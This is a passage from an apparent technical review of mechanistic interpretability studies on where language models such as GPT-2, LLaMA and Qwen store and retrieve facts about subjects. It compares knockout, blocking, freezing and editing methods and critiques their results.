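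When Choe and colleagues knocked out the early MLP sublayers, the objects rate fell sharply in most of the GPT models and in LLaMA-3.2-1B and LLaMA-3.1-8B. In most Qwen models, it fell sharply when they knocked out early attention. The restoration test also showed that early attention had a large effect in Qwen and in the distilled models built on it. Choe and colleagues concluded that Qwen-based models store much of their factual information in early attention.

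The division between model families has exceptions. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, knocking out early attention caused the clear drop, although restoration had shown no clear effect of attention. In GPT-2 Large, restoration did show an effect of early attention. Among the distilled models, the one built on LLaMA behaved like LLaMA, the 14-billion-parameter one built on Qwen depended on both kinds of sublayer, and the 7-billion-parameter one gave inconsistent results.

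### Why the three tests disagree

The severing test gave a different picture of Qwen. For each model, Choe and colleagues severed the layers where the restoration effect was most concentrated and measured how much of the effect disappeared:

| Model | MLP severed | Attention severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 70% | 31% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89% | 11% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 84% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 84% | 0% |

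By this measure, attention matters least in the two models where the other tests suggest it matters. Choe and colleagues attribute this to rerouting. If one attention layer can't bring some information to a position, another still can, whereas an MLP sublayer works on each token separately, so there is no similar way around a severed one. They conclude that severing doesn't properly suppress attention, and they trust the knockout more.

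Rerouting is plausible, but the two tests also differ in what they insert, where they insert it and what they measure. Severing inserts a corrupted output and measures the probability of the answer, while the knockout inserts zeros in five layers and counts related words. Severing attention in the same five layers and recording both outcomes in each test would show which difference matters.

All three results could also be correct without attention storing any facts. Early attention in Qwen may bring the parts of a name together, and the MLP sublayers may then look up facts about the whole name. In that case, restoring the clean attention output would repair the name and let the MLPs look up the facts. Severing the MLPs would remove most of that benefit, as it did. Severing attention would do little, because the restored vector already contains the assembled name. Knocking out early attention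 would leave the MLPs with an incomplete name, so the related words would disappear.

### Retrieving facts or assembling the name

To test part of this alternative, Choe and colleagues built a set of 100 facts whose subjects are a single token, so there are no name tokens to join. In the restoration test, early attention still had a stronger effect in two Qwen-based models than in the GPT models, so joining tokens can't be the whole explanation. Attention could still be passing on a transformed copy of the token's own vector, which the MLPs then use to look up facts. If the name is the first token, attention can read only that vector. Choe and colleagues didn't run the knockout test on this set, so whether its result holds for single-token names is unknown.

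Other studies of early attention also leave it unclear whether attention adds facts or only joins the tokens of a name. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Knowledge Updates*, traced 1,000 prompts through Qwen2.5-7B. The effect of attention peaked in roughly the first five layers, at the middle and last tokens of the subject, and that of the MLPs came later, mainly at the last token. They interpret attention as a second store of facts. But joining the tokens would also be expected to produce an effect that comes first and includes the middle of the name. Guo and colleagues found that attention heads after layer 2 affected the linear representation of an athlete's sport in the Gemma and Llama models they probed. They left these heads out of their account of fact lookup because the heads might only be joining tokens.

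*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested combinations of sublayers in a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words over several passes and lets every position attend to every other. Restoring the first layer's attention output had an effect of 0.238, and restoring the MLP outputs of the next eight layers had an effect of 0.781. Restoring both had an effect of 0.943. The paper interprets this as the MLPs retrieving facts using what the first attention layer writes. The results are consistent with that interpretation but don't establish it, because the two separate effects add up to slightly more than the joint effect.

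A more targeted experiment would block the last token of a name from attending to the name's earlier tokens and leave all other attention unchanged. If this does as much damage as zeroing attention, early attention is probably combining the name's tokens. If zeroing also does damage when the name is a single token, attention must be contributing something else.

### What zeroing removes besides the attribute

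A sublayer's output usually has a large part that is the same for every subject. Suppose an early MLP writes (8, 1) for basketball players and (8, −1) for baseball players. Only the second number depends on the sport. Zeroing the output also removes the 8, and later layers may malfunction because their input always includes it in normal use. The related words could then disappear even if this MLP had contributed none of them.

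The first layer evidently does basic processing on all words, so a knockout window that includes it removes much more than facts about the subject. In another experiment on GPT-2, Geva and colleagues fed early vectors to later attention sublayers and counted how often attention still extracted the answer. The rate was 0.05 with the raw embeddings of the relation's words and 0.59 with the vectors for the same words after a single layer.

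One remedy is to replace each output with its average over many subjects:

$$m_s^{\ell} \;\rightarrow\; \bar{m}^{\ell} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s'=1}^{n} m_{s'}^{\ell}$$

In the example, this gives (8, 0) if the two sports are equally common, which removes the sport and keeps the rest. Another option is to insert the same sublayer's output for a different subject. This keeps each output realistic, although it may not fit with the rest of the vector.

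The choice of method can change the conclusion. *Beyond Importance* (2026) ranked 24 components of GPT-2 Small, the attention and MLP parts of its 12 layers, by their effect on factual recall. The first MLP ranked ninth under zeroing but first under a method based on swapping outputs between prompts. This shows that zeroing can understate a component's role as well as exaggerate it, though the finding isn't about enrichment, because that MLP was mainly sensitive to the wording of the relation.

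Experiments that insert early MLP outputs, instead of zeroing them, also provide evidence that these sublayers add attributes. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer questions about pictures and are built on ordinary language models. In three of these models, they inserted the original language model's early MLP outputs for the name of the thing pictured, using questions that only the language model had answered correctly. This recovered 35% of the accuracy gap on average, compared with 16% when they chose the insertion point at random. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because it picked the insertion point that seemed most likely to produce the language model's answer. Still, inserting real outputs restored facts that the picture models had failed to recall.

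### Chance matches and tokenization

The objects rate has a higher chance level than the attributes rate. With exact matching in GPT-2, a random token has about a 2.3% chance of being on the candidate list. With a similarity threshold, it has a chance of matching every candidate. If the chance of reaching 0.7 with any one candidate is $q$, and we treat $n$ candidates as independent, the chance of at least one match is

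$$1-(1-q)^n$$

For 1,000 candidates, this is about 10% if $q$ is one in 10,000 and 63% if $q$ is one in 1,000. Candidates on the same list tend to resemble each other, so the true figures would be lower, but a tiny error rate per pair can still produce a large error rate per token. A knockout could then remove all information specific to the subject and still leave a substantial objects rate. It could also push the rate below chance if the damaged model mostly outputs punctuation and word fragments. The simplest safeguard is to score random tokens, and the tokens for a different subject, against the same list.

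Tokenization affects this floor, since a tokenizer that produces more whole words gives Sentence-BERT more to match. Differences in how high the objects rate is in GPT-2, LLaMA and Qwen may therefore have little to do with facts. Comparing attention and MLP knockouts within one model is safer, because both use the same tokenizer and the same lists.

That contrast could still depend on how the tokenizer splits names. Early attention has to combine more tokens when a name is split into four than when it is split into two. Tokenization also influences which facts pass the knowledge filter. Comparing models on a shared set of names that every tokenizer splits into the same number of tokens would remove most of these differences.

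Choe and colleagues found no single design feature that explains the pattern. LLaMA-3.2-1B's results resemble GPT-2's, although its vocabulary of 128,256 tokens is much closer in size to Qwen's roughly 152,000 than to GPT-2's 50,257. The width of the MLP sublayers and the number of attention heads don't separate the groups either, and neither does grouped-query attention, a memory-saving design that both LLaMA and Qwen use.

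The 17 models are closer to four independent cases (GPT-2, GPT-J, LLaMA 3 and Qwen 2.5) than to 17. Models in one series share a tokenizer and probably much of their training data, and the distilled models started from Qwen or LLaMA weights. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of architecture from the effect of training.

### Newer comparisons

Park and Jo (2026) ran causal tracing on LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*. In all four, the main early effect came from MLP sublayers in the early and middle layers, at the subject's last token. Qwen and Dream also had a secondary effect from early attention. Dream started from Qwen's weights and was then trained differently, so the attention effect probably comes from something Qwen had already learned.

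Park and Jo also zeroed MLP outputs ten layers at a time in the two diffusion models and measured the fall in the answer's log-probability. The layers that mattered were nearly the same as in causal tracing, with rank correlations of 0.95 for LLaDA and 0.98 for Dream. They didn't report a matching knockout of attention, so the result supports the location of the MLP effect but doesn't compare MLP with attention sublayers.

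Park and Jo's ranking for Qwen, with MLPs first and attention second, reverses the one from Choe and colleagues. This may be partly because Park and Jo restored sublayers in ten-layer windows, while Choe and colleagues describe restoring one layer at a time. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, when one layer was restored at a time, only the first layer's attention stood out, at about 0.23, and no MLP exceeded about 0.03. With ten-layer windows, the MLPs dominated. Restoring single layers favors an effect concentrated in one attention layer, while wider windows favor an effect spread over many MLPs. This doesn't explain the five-layer knockout results, but it is a good reason to report several window sizes.

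Early attention also affects the answer in models other than Qwen. Venhoff and colleagues used a gradient-based approximation of activation patching on 100 correct answers per model. In every Llama, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 language model they tested, both early attention and early MLP sublayers at the name's tokens affected the answer. They combined the results for all the name's tokens, so part of the attention effect may come from tokens before the last one.

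Mixture-of-experts models replace the MLP sublayer with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that activates a few of them for each token. An experimenter can knock out the whole block or a single expert, and in the second case must also decide whether the router can activate another expert in its place.

Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, kept the router's choices fixed. In layer 44 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates eight of 128 experts, restoring a single expert gave 51.4% of the average benefit of restoring the whole block. In Mixtral-8x7B, which activates two of eight, the expert they selected had no special effect, but restoring the pair the router chose helped more than restoring other pairs. They restored outputs at the end of the prompt, so the results concern producing the answer rather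 than enriching the subject.

*Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each sublayer directly raised the log-probability of the answer. The MLPs or experts contributed more in total than attention in all three mixture-of-experts models and all three ordinary ones, from 7.36 against 3.18 in Qwen 1.5-MoE to 4.98 against 4.40 in OLMoE. The first 13 of Qwen 1.5-MoE's 24 layers supplied only 6.1% of its expert total. Early enrichment would contribute little to this measure even if it were essential, because it affects the answer indirectly, through the later attention that reads the subject representation.

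The same paper shows that a knockout can mislead in such a model. Qwen 1.5-MoE has a shared expert that is always active, and the right answer is normally among the model's top ten tokens 85% of the time. This fell to 3% with only the shared expert active, and to zero with only the two highest-ranked routed experts. Each removal eliminates nearly all of the performance, so neither result can show where the facts are.

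### Applying this to nationality

In the nationality study, the knockout should replace sublayer outputs with their average over people instead of with zero, and the outcome should be a probe's accuracy on the 20 countries. Suppose accuracy is 78% with nothing replaced, 45% with early attention replaced, 50% with early MLPs replaced, and 44% with both replaced. Replacing attention alone lowers accuracy by 33 points and replacing MLPs alone lowers it by 28, but replacing both lowers it by only 34. The MLPs therefore add almost nothing once attention is replaced, as expected if they need the assembled name. If the two kinds of sublayer contributed independently, the joint loss would be closer to 61 points, the sum of the separate losses.

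It also helps to use two probes. A probe trained on normal vectors may fail after a knockout even if the vectors still carry nationality, because their format has changed. A second probe, trained on the altered vectors of other people, checks for this. If it recovers most of the accuracy, the knockout changed the form of the information without removing it. If neither probe loses much accuracy, the knocked-out sublayers may still contribute, since a model can often build the same attribute through other layers.

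## Freezing and blocking the subject representation to see when the attribute suffices

Knocking out sublayers shows which ones help add an attribute to the subject representation, but not how much of this processing the model needs before it can answer. An experimenter can test this by blocking other positions from attending to the subject representation at particular layers, or by freezing the representation at an early layer and letting the rest of the computation continue.

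### Blocking attention to the subject

In their blocking experiments, Geva and colleagues kept the final position, such as "by" in "Beats Music is owned by", from reading the subject. They call the method attention knockout. Each attention head $j$ computes a score for how much position $r$ reads from position $c$, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. To block the connection at layer $\ell$, they set the mask term in the score to

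$$M_{rc}^{\ell,j} = -\infty \quad\text{for every head } j$$

This makes the weight zero, and the remaining positions share the attention it would have received.

They blocked windows of nine layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking the subject lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%, but this figure depends on the window size, because wider windows caused larger drops. In GPT-2, blocking the relation's words had a large effect with wider windows but no visible effect with a single-layer window.

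Blocking can't undo earlier transfers, and Geva and colleagues point out that information may have already passed between the two positions in layers below the window. Information can also move indirectly, from "Music" to "owned" and then to "by". The peak in the blocking curve therefore shows where the main direct transfer to the final position happens, but the attribute may have been ready many layers earlier.

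Other models show a similar transfer. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) found it in layers 10 to 20, for both English and non-English prompts. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) blocked attention to the subject in LLaMA-3-8B and, separately, corrupted the subject's vectors. Both interventions strongly changed the output for correct answers and for one kind of error, such as giving Barack Obama's birthplace as Chicago, a city closely associated with him. The blocking result for these errors is partly due to how they were selected, which was by how much the output depended on attention to the subject. The corruption result is less affected by that selection. Together, the tests show that a large effect means the model uses its representation of the subject, whether or not the answer is true.

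### What a rank of 1,000 says about the attributes rate

Geva and colleagues call it an extraction event when an attention sublayer's addition to the final position has the model's eventual answer as its top-scoring token. They counted the queries with at least one such event while blocking different positions:

| Positions the final position can't read | GPT-2 | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 76.7% |
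| The whole subject | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Everything outside the subject, itself included | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| Everything except the subject's last token and itself | 44.4% | 34.8% |

In GPT-2, extraction is higher when the final position can read only from itself and the subject's last token than when either the subject or everything outside it is blocked. This supports the view that the attribute comes from the subject's last token and the request for it from the final position. The GPT-J figures support this view less well, because extraction there is higher when the final position can read only from the whole subject.

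When the subject representation is projected onto the vocabulary, the answer ranks about 1,000th on average. This is in the top 2% of about 50,000 tokens, but far outside the top 50 that the attributes rate counts. A vector can therefore have an attributes rate near 50% even if the attribute the prompt asks for is not among the matches. For Beats Music, the matching tokens could all be words about music and technology, while "Apple" ranks several hundred places lower.

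However, a few very low-ranked answers can distort an average rank. If half the answers ranked 10th and the other half 1,989th, the average would also be 999.5, even though half the answers would be in the top 50. The median and the share of answers in the top 50 would be more informative.

A low rank also doesn't mean that the vector lacks the attribute, since an attention head can read directions that barely affect the prediction head's output. The attention head may also supply part of the fact itself. In 30.2% of GPT-2's extraction events and 39.3% of GPT-J's, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights link a token of the name to the answer, such as a GPT-2 head that links "iPod" to "Apple". This analysis only approximates what the heads do, because it applies them to raw token embeddings, whereas in normal use they read enriched vectors.

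### Attributes that arrive without being asked for

The account of recall from 2023 has the final position use the relation to select an attribute. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that much of the transfer is less selective. They studied Pythia 2.8B on 106 handwritten prompts covering ten relations, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". To see what a head contributes, they split its output by the position it reads from and multiplied each part by the output matrix. Without the normalization steps, the contribution of position $k$ through head $h$ to the token scores is

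$$E\,\big(\alpha_{k}^{h}\,W^{h}x_k\big)$$

where $\alpha_k^h$ is the attention weight from the final position to position $k$, $W^h$ is the head's matrix and $E$ is the output matrix.

Some attention heads, called subject heads, get at least ten times as much of their effect on the right answer from the subject's tokens as from the relation's. These heads often pass on the same attribute whichever relation the prompt contains. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises the score of "basketball". Relation heads instead draw mainly on the relation's tokens and promote many possible answers, such as a range of countries, largely regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both. The MLP sublayers at the final position also promote many possible answers.

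The right answer scores highest because both the subject heads and the relation heads raise it. For the Colosseum, the subject heads raise Italy and Rome, the relation heads raise Italy, Spain and other countries, and Italy has the highest total. Subject heads supplied 18% of the right answer's score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP sublayers 30%. These figures leave out several components that lowered the score. The unrequested attributes remain visible in the output. For "Tom Brady plays the sport of", "football" ranked first and "quarterback" fifth.

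Heads do sometimes select an attribute based on the relation. Chughtai and colleagues found one head that attended more to the subject when the prompt asked for a country or city, but they found only a handful of such cases, all involving countries. Their dataset is small and favours facts with simple, common answers, so the shares may differ in other datasets. Still, an attribute's presence at the final position is weak evidence that the model has matched it to the question.

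The same study shows how attention knockout can miss an indirect route. In the larger Pythia 6.9B, a relation head took "basketball" from the words "plays the sport of" rather than from the name. Blocking attention from those words to the name removed the head's preference for the correct sport, so some head had evidently copied facts about the player to those words first. Blocking only the attention from the final position to "Jordan" would have left that route open.

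### Locking the name at one layer

Freezing stops the subject representation from developing further, but doesn't remove its contribution as blocking does. Geva and colleagues did a form of this when they fed early vectors to GPT-2's later attention sublayers. When they used the subject's vectors from layers 0, 1, 5, 10 and 20, extraction events became up to 50% less frequent. Using early vectors for other positions had a weaker effect, so the subject seems to need more processing than the relation does. The test doesn't show how often the model's answer would have changed, because a model can answer correctly without any single attention sublayer ranking the answer first.

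Hochman and colleagues measured the answer itself, using an operation they call lock. It takes the subject's vectors after layer $\ell$ and writes them over the subject's vectors at every later layer. All other positions continue to run normally and read the frozen vectors. The sufficient layer is the earliest one at which this leaves the answer unchanged:

$$\ell_{\text{attr}} = \min\big\{\ell : M(P \mid \text{lock at } \ell) = M(P)\big\}$$

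Here $M(P)$ is the model's top token for prompt $P$. The operation covers all the tokens of the name, so the result concerns all of them, not just the last.

For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", freezing the name's representation too early produces a generic continuation such as "The". Freezing it at layer 9 produces "German", so layer 9 is the sufficient layer for this prompt.

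The next question is whether the name needs every layer up to that point. For this, Hochman and colleagues use an operation called isolate, which sends the name through a chosen set of layers and fills the skipped ones with vectors for someone else. The search works as follows:

1. Run the model on "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", which gives "English", and save the vectors at the name. The replacement name must have the same number of tokens and sit in the same positions.
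2. Feed Merkel's raw embeddings directly into a later layer, with Gates's vectors in the layers before it. Jumping to layer 5 gives "English", so that jump is too long. Layer 4 is the highest layer that still gives "German".
3. Start again from the output of layer 4 and find the longest jump that works. This leads to layer 8, with Gates's vectors in layers 5 to 7.
4. Continue until locking the latest output gives "German" or the path reaches layer 9.

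At each step, the model must answer "German" both when the layers after the latest jump run normally and when the name is also locked from layer 9 on. Gates's vectors fill the skipped layers. Later positions can still read from those layers, but the vectors there point to "English", so they can't be the source of "German".

### Short paths and alternative ones

Hochman and colleagues applied the search to 2,000 CounterFact prompts per model, all with single-token answers that the model got right. They then repeated it without the upper limit at the sufficient layer, to see whether deeper layers could do the same job. These are the averages:

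| | LLaMA 3.1 8B, primary | LLaMA, alternative | Qwen3 8B, primary | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer where the path ends | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
| Steps in the path | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
| Layers skipped | 0.7 | 6.46 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

Layers are numbered from 0, so a sufficient layer of 4.61 means the name has passed through 5.61 of LLaMA's 32 layers, or about 18%. For Qwen, it has passed through 8.97 of 36, or 25%. The embeddings also count as a step, so LLaMA's primary paths have 5.91 steps (5.61 layers plus one, minus 0.7 skipped). For some facts, the sufficient layer was as late as 15 or 20.

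Hochman and colleagues describe retrieval as non-contiguous, meaning it skips layers. That description fits Qwen, where 78.6% of the primary paths skip at least one layer, better than LLaMA, where 33.1% do. The evidence that retrieval takes several steps is stronger, since nearly all paths in both models include more than one layer after the embeddings.

The second search found a different path for 80.1% of LLaMA's facts and 82.7% of Qwen's. The layers were also partly interchangeable. For 35.4% of LLaMA's prompts and 32.8% of Qwen's, joining the beginning of a primary path to the end of the alternative one produced at least one working hybrid. This redundancy makes it hard to say that a particular layer stores the fact. But the experiment forces the model to use the alternative paths, and Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that it may not use them in a normal run.

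### Whether the frozen vectors are enough by themselves

The word "sufficient" needs care, because locking the name at layer 9 leaves layers 0 to 8 untouched. Later positions may already have read something useful from Merkel's vectors in those layers. Hochman and colleagues therefore ran four more tests. The percentages are failure rates, meaning the share of primary paths for which the model no longer gave the right answer:

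| Test | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the path, then overwrite the name with another subject's vectors | 99.50% | 99.40% |
| Put the sufficient vectors in all later layers, and the other subject's vectors in all earlier ones | 44.50% | 56.05% |
| Put the sufficient vectors in the path's layers and all later ones | 34.45% | 53.20% |
| Put the sufficient vectors in every layer | 37.00% | 62.65% |

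The overwriting test shows that the final answer depends on the representation at the name's position in later layers. If that representation is replaced with the one for Gates, the model almost never answers "German", even though it has already processed the original name. Evidently, the attribute has not yet reached the final position in a form that could survive the replacement.

In the second test, the sufficient vectors have to produce the answer without help from earlier layers, and they fail in about half the cases. Hochman and colleagues conclude that the model often uses the earlier states as well. Interference could also cause failures, because the earlier layers in this test supply information about the wrong person. The test in the last row removes Gates altogether, which lowers LLaMA's failure rate by only 7.5 points and raises Qwen's by 6.6, so interference can't easily account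 for all the failures. But this test has its own flaw, because it gives the first layers vectors from a depth they never normally receive.

A comparison with Agarwal suggests that the frozen state is often a weak signal. When Agarwal replaced one subject's vector with another's at early and middle layers, the model nearly always gave the new subject's answer, even though the layers below had processed the original subject. But Agarwal let later layers keep updating the new vector. A vector frozen at the sufficient layer may contain just enough to produce the answer when nothing contradicts it, but too little to outweigh traces of another name. Agarwal's prompts were also simpler, so running both versions on the same facts would be a better test.

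Hochman and colleagues also tested directly whether information has to move early from the name to later positions. They gave a path layer the other subject's vectors as input, but restored its outputs at the name to their correct values. Later positions could then get only the wrong subject's information from that layer, while the name's vectors developed as before. If the answer stayed the same, the layer was needed only to transform the name's vectors.

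At least one layer had to pass correct information to later positions in 50.1% of LLaMA's primary paths and 63.8% of Qwen's. For alternative paths, the shares were 80.6% and 82.4%. About 15% of all paths needed a correct transfer from layer 0, which surprised the researchers because they did not expect the model to have computed the attribute by then. This is possibly because the tokens of the name are passed to later positions, where part of the lookup happens.

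### How the search affects the result

The path search is greedy and always takes the longest possible jump. Suppose the longest first jump goes to layer 4, after which the name needs layers 5, 6, 7 and 8. A shorter jump to layer 3 might have allowed a direct jump to layer 8, but the search would miss this two-layer path. Hochman and colleagues therefore regard the redundancy they found as a lower bound.

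The vectors from other subjects also affect the paths. In a second version of the search, Hochman and colleagues filled the skipped layers with the name's own most recent state on the path. The number of steps barely changed (LLaMA's primary paths averaged 5.88 instead of 5.91), but the alternative paths ended much later, at layer 17.73 instead of 13.93 in LLaMA and 20.87 instead of 18.06 in Qwen. The researchers suggest that conflicting information makes the model compute the attribute earlier. The depth of an alternative path therefore depends partly on the method. The primary paths are less sensitive to the method, but mainly because the sufficient layer limits them from the start.

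The definition of the sufficient layer is lenient in two ways, although finding that layer requires neither greedy search nor another subject. The definition requires only that "German" stay the top token, so the probability could fall from 90% to 30% without counting as a change. It also takes the earliest success, even if locking the name one layer later would fail. With some 30 layers to try, an occasional chance success will lower the average. A stricter measure would require success at that layer and all later ones, and would include the loss of probability. Running the prompt with a neutral subject would also help, because a common answer such as "English" may depend little on the name.

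### Why the curves peak so much later

In LLaMA 3.1 8B, the average sufficient layer is 4.61, yet the linear map that Ravfogel and colleagues trained on facts about people scored highest at layer 28 of the same model. The attributes rate in GPT-2 was also still rising in the upper layers. Part of the gap arises because the sufficient layer marks where freezing starts to work, while layer 28 is where the map's score peaks. Probes for athletes' sports in Llama-3-8B improved mostly over layers 2 to 8, close to where freezing starts to work.

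A linear probe has to extract the attribute from the vector in one step. After a freeze at layer 5, however, the model still has 26 layers in which other positions can read the frozen vectors through many attention heads and process the results with MLP sublayers. The frozen vectors may therefore hold the attribute in a form that no probe can read. Or they may hold little more than the person's identity, because the model can recall the fact after the intervention, as with Patchscopes.

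Several findings suggest that other positions take part in recall. In GPT-2, Geva and colleagues found that an MLP sublayer at the final position ranked the answer first in 31.3% of queries. For facts that a model learned in additional training, *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) traced one route of recall to MLP sublayers at the last token in the final layers. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studied facts that change over time and found that information about the date reaches the answer both through the subject and directly through the final position. For those facts, even a fully enriched subject representation isn't the model's only source of information.

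Early processing could still be enough to establish who the subject is. For 99% of entities, Yona and colleagues found the neuron most specific to the entity in layers 0 to 5 of a 28-layer model. Suppressing that neuron selectively damaged recall about its entity in 131 of 200 cases. Hochman and colleagues found less sign of an explicit identity. Using Patchscopes, they recovered the full name from a layer on the primary path in only 12.9% of LLaMA's cases and 9.1% of Qwen's. But they read only the name's last token, whereas the lock preserves all of its tokens, so the model could combine them later.

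A third reason for the gap is that the attributes rate covers everything related to the subject, while the sufficient layer concerns one fact in one prompt. Merkel's mother tongue may be available at layer 9 while later layers are still adding words about her party or her time in office. Other late changes described in the section on layer curves, such as the strengthening of an existing attribute, also need not affect whether "German" ranks first.

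The linear relational embeddings show how the answer's position affects a peak. For athletes' sports in GPT-J, Hernandez and colleagues found that the map worked from about layer 7 to layer 17 and then failed abruptly. They suggest that the model erases information about the sport to make room for predicting the next word. The method itself could also explain the failure, because the map comes from the slopes between the subject representation and the answer, which shrink once the final position has received the subject's information. When Hernandez and colleagues removed the relation's words, so that "basketball" directly followed the name, the map kept improving in later layers. Both explanations predict this, because the name's last token is then also the position that produces the answer.

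In Agarwal's results for Llama-3-8B, replacing the vector at the subject stopped changing the answer around layers 20 to 22, where replacing the vector at the final position began to change it. If the facts are comparable, the subject representation is sufficient for the answer from about layer 5, but the model doesn't finish moving the information to the final position until about 15 layers later. The model keeps revising the subject vector in the meantime, so a probe can become more accurate even though this answer no longer needs the revisions.

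For the nationality study, the experimenter would plot the probe's accuracy alongside the share of people for whom the model still gives the right country after a freeze. If a freeze at layer 6 preserves the answer for 85% of people, while the probe at that layer scores 60%, barely above the 58% from names alone, the vector probably identifies the person without yet giving the country in a linear form. To check whether the final position completes the lookup, the experimenter can replace its MLP outputs with their averages over many people, once with the name frozen and once without. If the replacement eliminates many more right answers when the name is frozen, those sublayers are supplying information that enrichment would normally have added.

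## Editing or erasing an attribute to see whether the model uses it

Freezing and blocking act on the whole subject representation, so they can't show which of its attributes an answer depends on. A probe can't either, because it might read nationality from Joe Montana's vector at layer 15 even if the model used that information in an earlier layer or gets it from directions the probe doesn't use.

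Three kinds of intervention change one attribute and are meant to leave the rest of the vector unchanged. An edit adds a calculated change to the vector, a swap replaces the attribute's part of the vector with the same part of another subject's vector, and an erasure removes whatever separates one value of the attribute from another. Edits and swaps test whether changing the attribute is enough to change the model's answer, while erasure tests whether the model can answer without the attribute.

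### From trumpet to guitar

Running a linear relational embedding (LRE), $o \approx \beta Ws + b$, backwards gives an edit. Let $s$ and $o$ belong to Miles Davis, whose instrument is the trumpet, and $s'$ and $o'$ to Cat Stevens, whose instrument is the guitar. If the approximation holds for both, subtracting one equation from the other removes the offset:

$$o' - o = \beta W(s' - s) \quad\Rightarrow\quad s' - s = \tfrac{1}{\beta}W^{-1}(o' - o)$$

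Hernandez and colleagues changed this formula in two ways. They dropped the factor $1/\beta$ because the edits worked better when they were larger, which makes an edit in GPT-J 2.25 times as long as the derivation implies. They also replaced the inverse with a low-rank pseudoinverse $W^{\dagger}$:

$$\Delta s = W^{\dagger}(o' - o)$$

The pseudoinverse is needed because $W$ stretches some directions far more than others, and a full inverse divides by each stretch factor. Suppose two of the factors are 10 and 0.01, and $o' - o$ has a real difference of 5 along the first direction and noise of 0.1 along the second. The full inverse turns these into 0.5 and 10, so the edit is mostly noise. The pseudoinverse keeps only the directions with the largest factors. Edits improved as the number of directions kept rose to about 256 of GPT-J's 4,096, then got worse.

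For Miles Davis, the edit takes four steps:

1. Run "Miles Davis plays the" and save $s$ at "Davis" and $o$ at the end of the prompt.
2. Run "Cat Stevens plays the" and save $o'$.
3. Compute $\Delta s = W^{\dagger}(o' - o)$.
4. Run the first prompt again with $s + \Delta s$ in place of $s$, and check whether "guitar" is now the top token.

Before the edit, GPT-J continued with "trumpet in his band", and afterward with "guitar live with his band". A similar edit made Google the creator of Siri, and the model then generated text that included Google Maps.

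Hernandez and colleagues call the success rate of these edits "causality". It averaged 81% over their relations in GPT-J, compared with 59% for reading the answer, which they call "faithfulness". Across different prompt wordings, edits succeeded for 92% to 94% of capitals, 90% of athletes' sports and 55% to 58% of occupations. Editing is probably easier than reading because the edit only has to push the vector far enough in roughly the right direction for the model's remaining layers to produce the new answer.

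Relations with high faithfulness also tended to have high causality, with a correlation of 0.84. This overstates the relationship, because Hernandez and colleagues picked $\beta$ to make the two scores agree. With $\beta = 1$, the correlation was 0.58. It was also lower, at 0.74, when they chose each relation's layer and rank for the best faithfulness instead of the best causality.

Hernandez and colleagues compared the edits with replacing Davis's whole vector by Stevens's. The two success rates rose and fell together across the layers, and both dropped in later layers, sometimes even where the answer could still be decoded with the map. They suggest that later positions had already received information about the original subject from earlier layers. If replacing the whole vector also fails in a late layer, a failed edit there is therefore no evidence that the model doesn't use the attribute.

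Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, introduced REMEDI, which trains an edit directly. It takes the model's own vector for a phrase such as "plays the oboe", applies a learned matrix and offset, and adds the result to the vector at the subject's name. Training raises the probability of a fitting continuation, such as "the concert hall" after "John went to work at", and penalizes changes to the model's predictions for the words in between. In one test, GPT-J chose among 28 occupations for people identified only by first name. The edit raised accuracy from 55% to 71% when the prompt included a sentence from the person's biography, and from 5% to 66% when it did not.

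Training searches for any vector that produces the right words, so a successful edit shows that the model can use an occupation written at the name, but not that it normally stores occupations in this form. The edits can also change other attributes. After an edit changed the Swiss mathematician Leonhard Euler's field to opera, GPT-J wrote that he was born in Venice and studied in Rome.

### Swapping one attribute and keeping the others

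*RAVEL* measures this kind of spillover. Given the vectors for Paris and Tokyo, a method has to find the part that carries, for example, the continent. After the swap, the model should place Paris in Asia but still say that people there speak French. If the rows of $Q$ are the directions that the method selects, the new vector is

$$h_{\text{new}} = (I - Q^{\top}Q)\,h_{\text{Paris}} + Q^{\top}Q\,h_{\text{Tokyo}}$$

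The Cause score is the share of questions about the swapped attribute that now get Tokyo's answer. The Iso (isolation) score is the share of questions about other attributes that still get the answer for Paris. The Disentangle score is the average of the two. Making no edit gives a Disentangle score close to 50%, because the Iso score is close to 100% and the Cause score is close to 0%.

The paper tested eight methods on Llama-2-7B at the last token of the name. These are the Disentangle scores, averaged over five types of entity:

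| Method | What it swaps | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | The whole vector | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| PCA | Principal components that a probe selects | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder | Learned features that a probe selects | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| RLAP | Directions whose removal defeats a linear probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| DBM | Single coordinates, trained on swaps | 52.2% | 49.8% |
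| MDBM | As DBM, also trained to preserve other attributes | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| DAS | Any directions, trained on swaps | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| MDAS | As DAS, also trained to preserve other attributes | 60.1% | 65.6% |

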